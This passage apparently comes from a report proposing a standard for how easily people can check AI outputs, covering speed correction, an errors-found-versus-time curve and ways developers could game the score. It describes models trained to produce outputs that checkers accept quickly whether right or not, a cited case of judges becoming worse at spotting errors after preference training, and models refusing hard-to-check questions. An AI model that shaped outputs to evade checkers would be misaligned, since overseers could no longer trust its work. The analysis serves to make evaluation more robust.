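Worledge and colleagues corrected for reading speed, which keeps slow readers from making one system look harder to check. But this correction can also hide differences in expertise, which are part of what the standard should measure. If a novice takes twice as long as an expert on every document in a field, adjusting for their usual speeds makes the two look the same. Measuring each person's reading speed on a plain text outside the field would avoid most of this problem. Researchers could also assign outputs at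 random to enough people that reading speeds even out, which keeps the results in minutes. Dividing by the length of the output would be a mistake, because a needlessly long answer takes its reader more time.

### A curve of errors found against time

The results could be a single score or a curve showing what share of errors people find as they spend more time. The table compares two invented systems. People take five minutes on average to find each error in System A's outputs. In System B's outputs, they find 70% of the errors, taking two minutes on average for each, and never find the rest.

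| Minutes of checking | Errors found, System A | Errors found, System B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 44% |
| 5 | 63% | 64% |
| 10 | 86% | 70% |
| 20 | 98% | 70% |

B looks easier to check with a two-minute limit, but A is clearly better with ten minutes, and no amount of extra time would make B safe for work where errors do serious harm. A single number can't show this. The curve also lets readers choose their own trade-off, as Lijo's break-even price does.

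But measuring a curve takes a lot of checking time. Researchers would need separate trials for each time limit, since someone who knows they have two minutes works differently from someone with twenty. If each of the four limits had 100 wrong outputs, plus 100 correct ones to measure false rejections, checking would take up to 123 hours for every system tested, and each percentage of errors found could still be off by up to ten points. To save time, a standard might test only two limits, a short one and a long one.

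### Ways to game the score

Developers will train their models to do well on any score that affects sales. If the score counts only minutes, the easiest way to improve it is to write outputs that people accept quickly, whether or not they are right. Zhu and colleagues saw a possible sign of this after training one open model on preferences between answers. The judges, which were language models, became worse at spotting some of its wrong answers to school mathematics problems. On wrong answers they had misjudged without seeing the reasoning, their accuracy with the reasoning fell from 72% to 60% after the training. Counting the errors that checkers miss, as well as time, makes this kind of training less rewarding.

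Another weakness of a score based on the share of errors caught is that it can rise when a system makes more errors. If a system makes ten errors per hundred outputs and checkers catch five, the score is 50%. If the developer lets the system make ten more obvious errors, checkers catch 15 out of 20, or 75%. The system looks easier to check, although just as many errors escape and people have more to repair. Reporting escaped errors per hundred outputs, along with the time spent on repairs, would reveal this.

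A system can also refuse the questions whose answers would be hardest to check, so the standard should count refusals. The clock should start when somebody first sees the output, because a later start can miss some of the checking, such as when a programmer reads an agent's code before opening a pull request.

Litvak released his papers, his planted errors and his results so that other researchers could repeat the test. But models may later be trained on published test materials, and developers could adjust their models' outputs so that the published kinds of error stand out while others remain hidden. Keeping some outputs secret and replacing them regularly would help, but would make the results harder for outsiders to verify.
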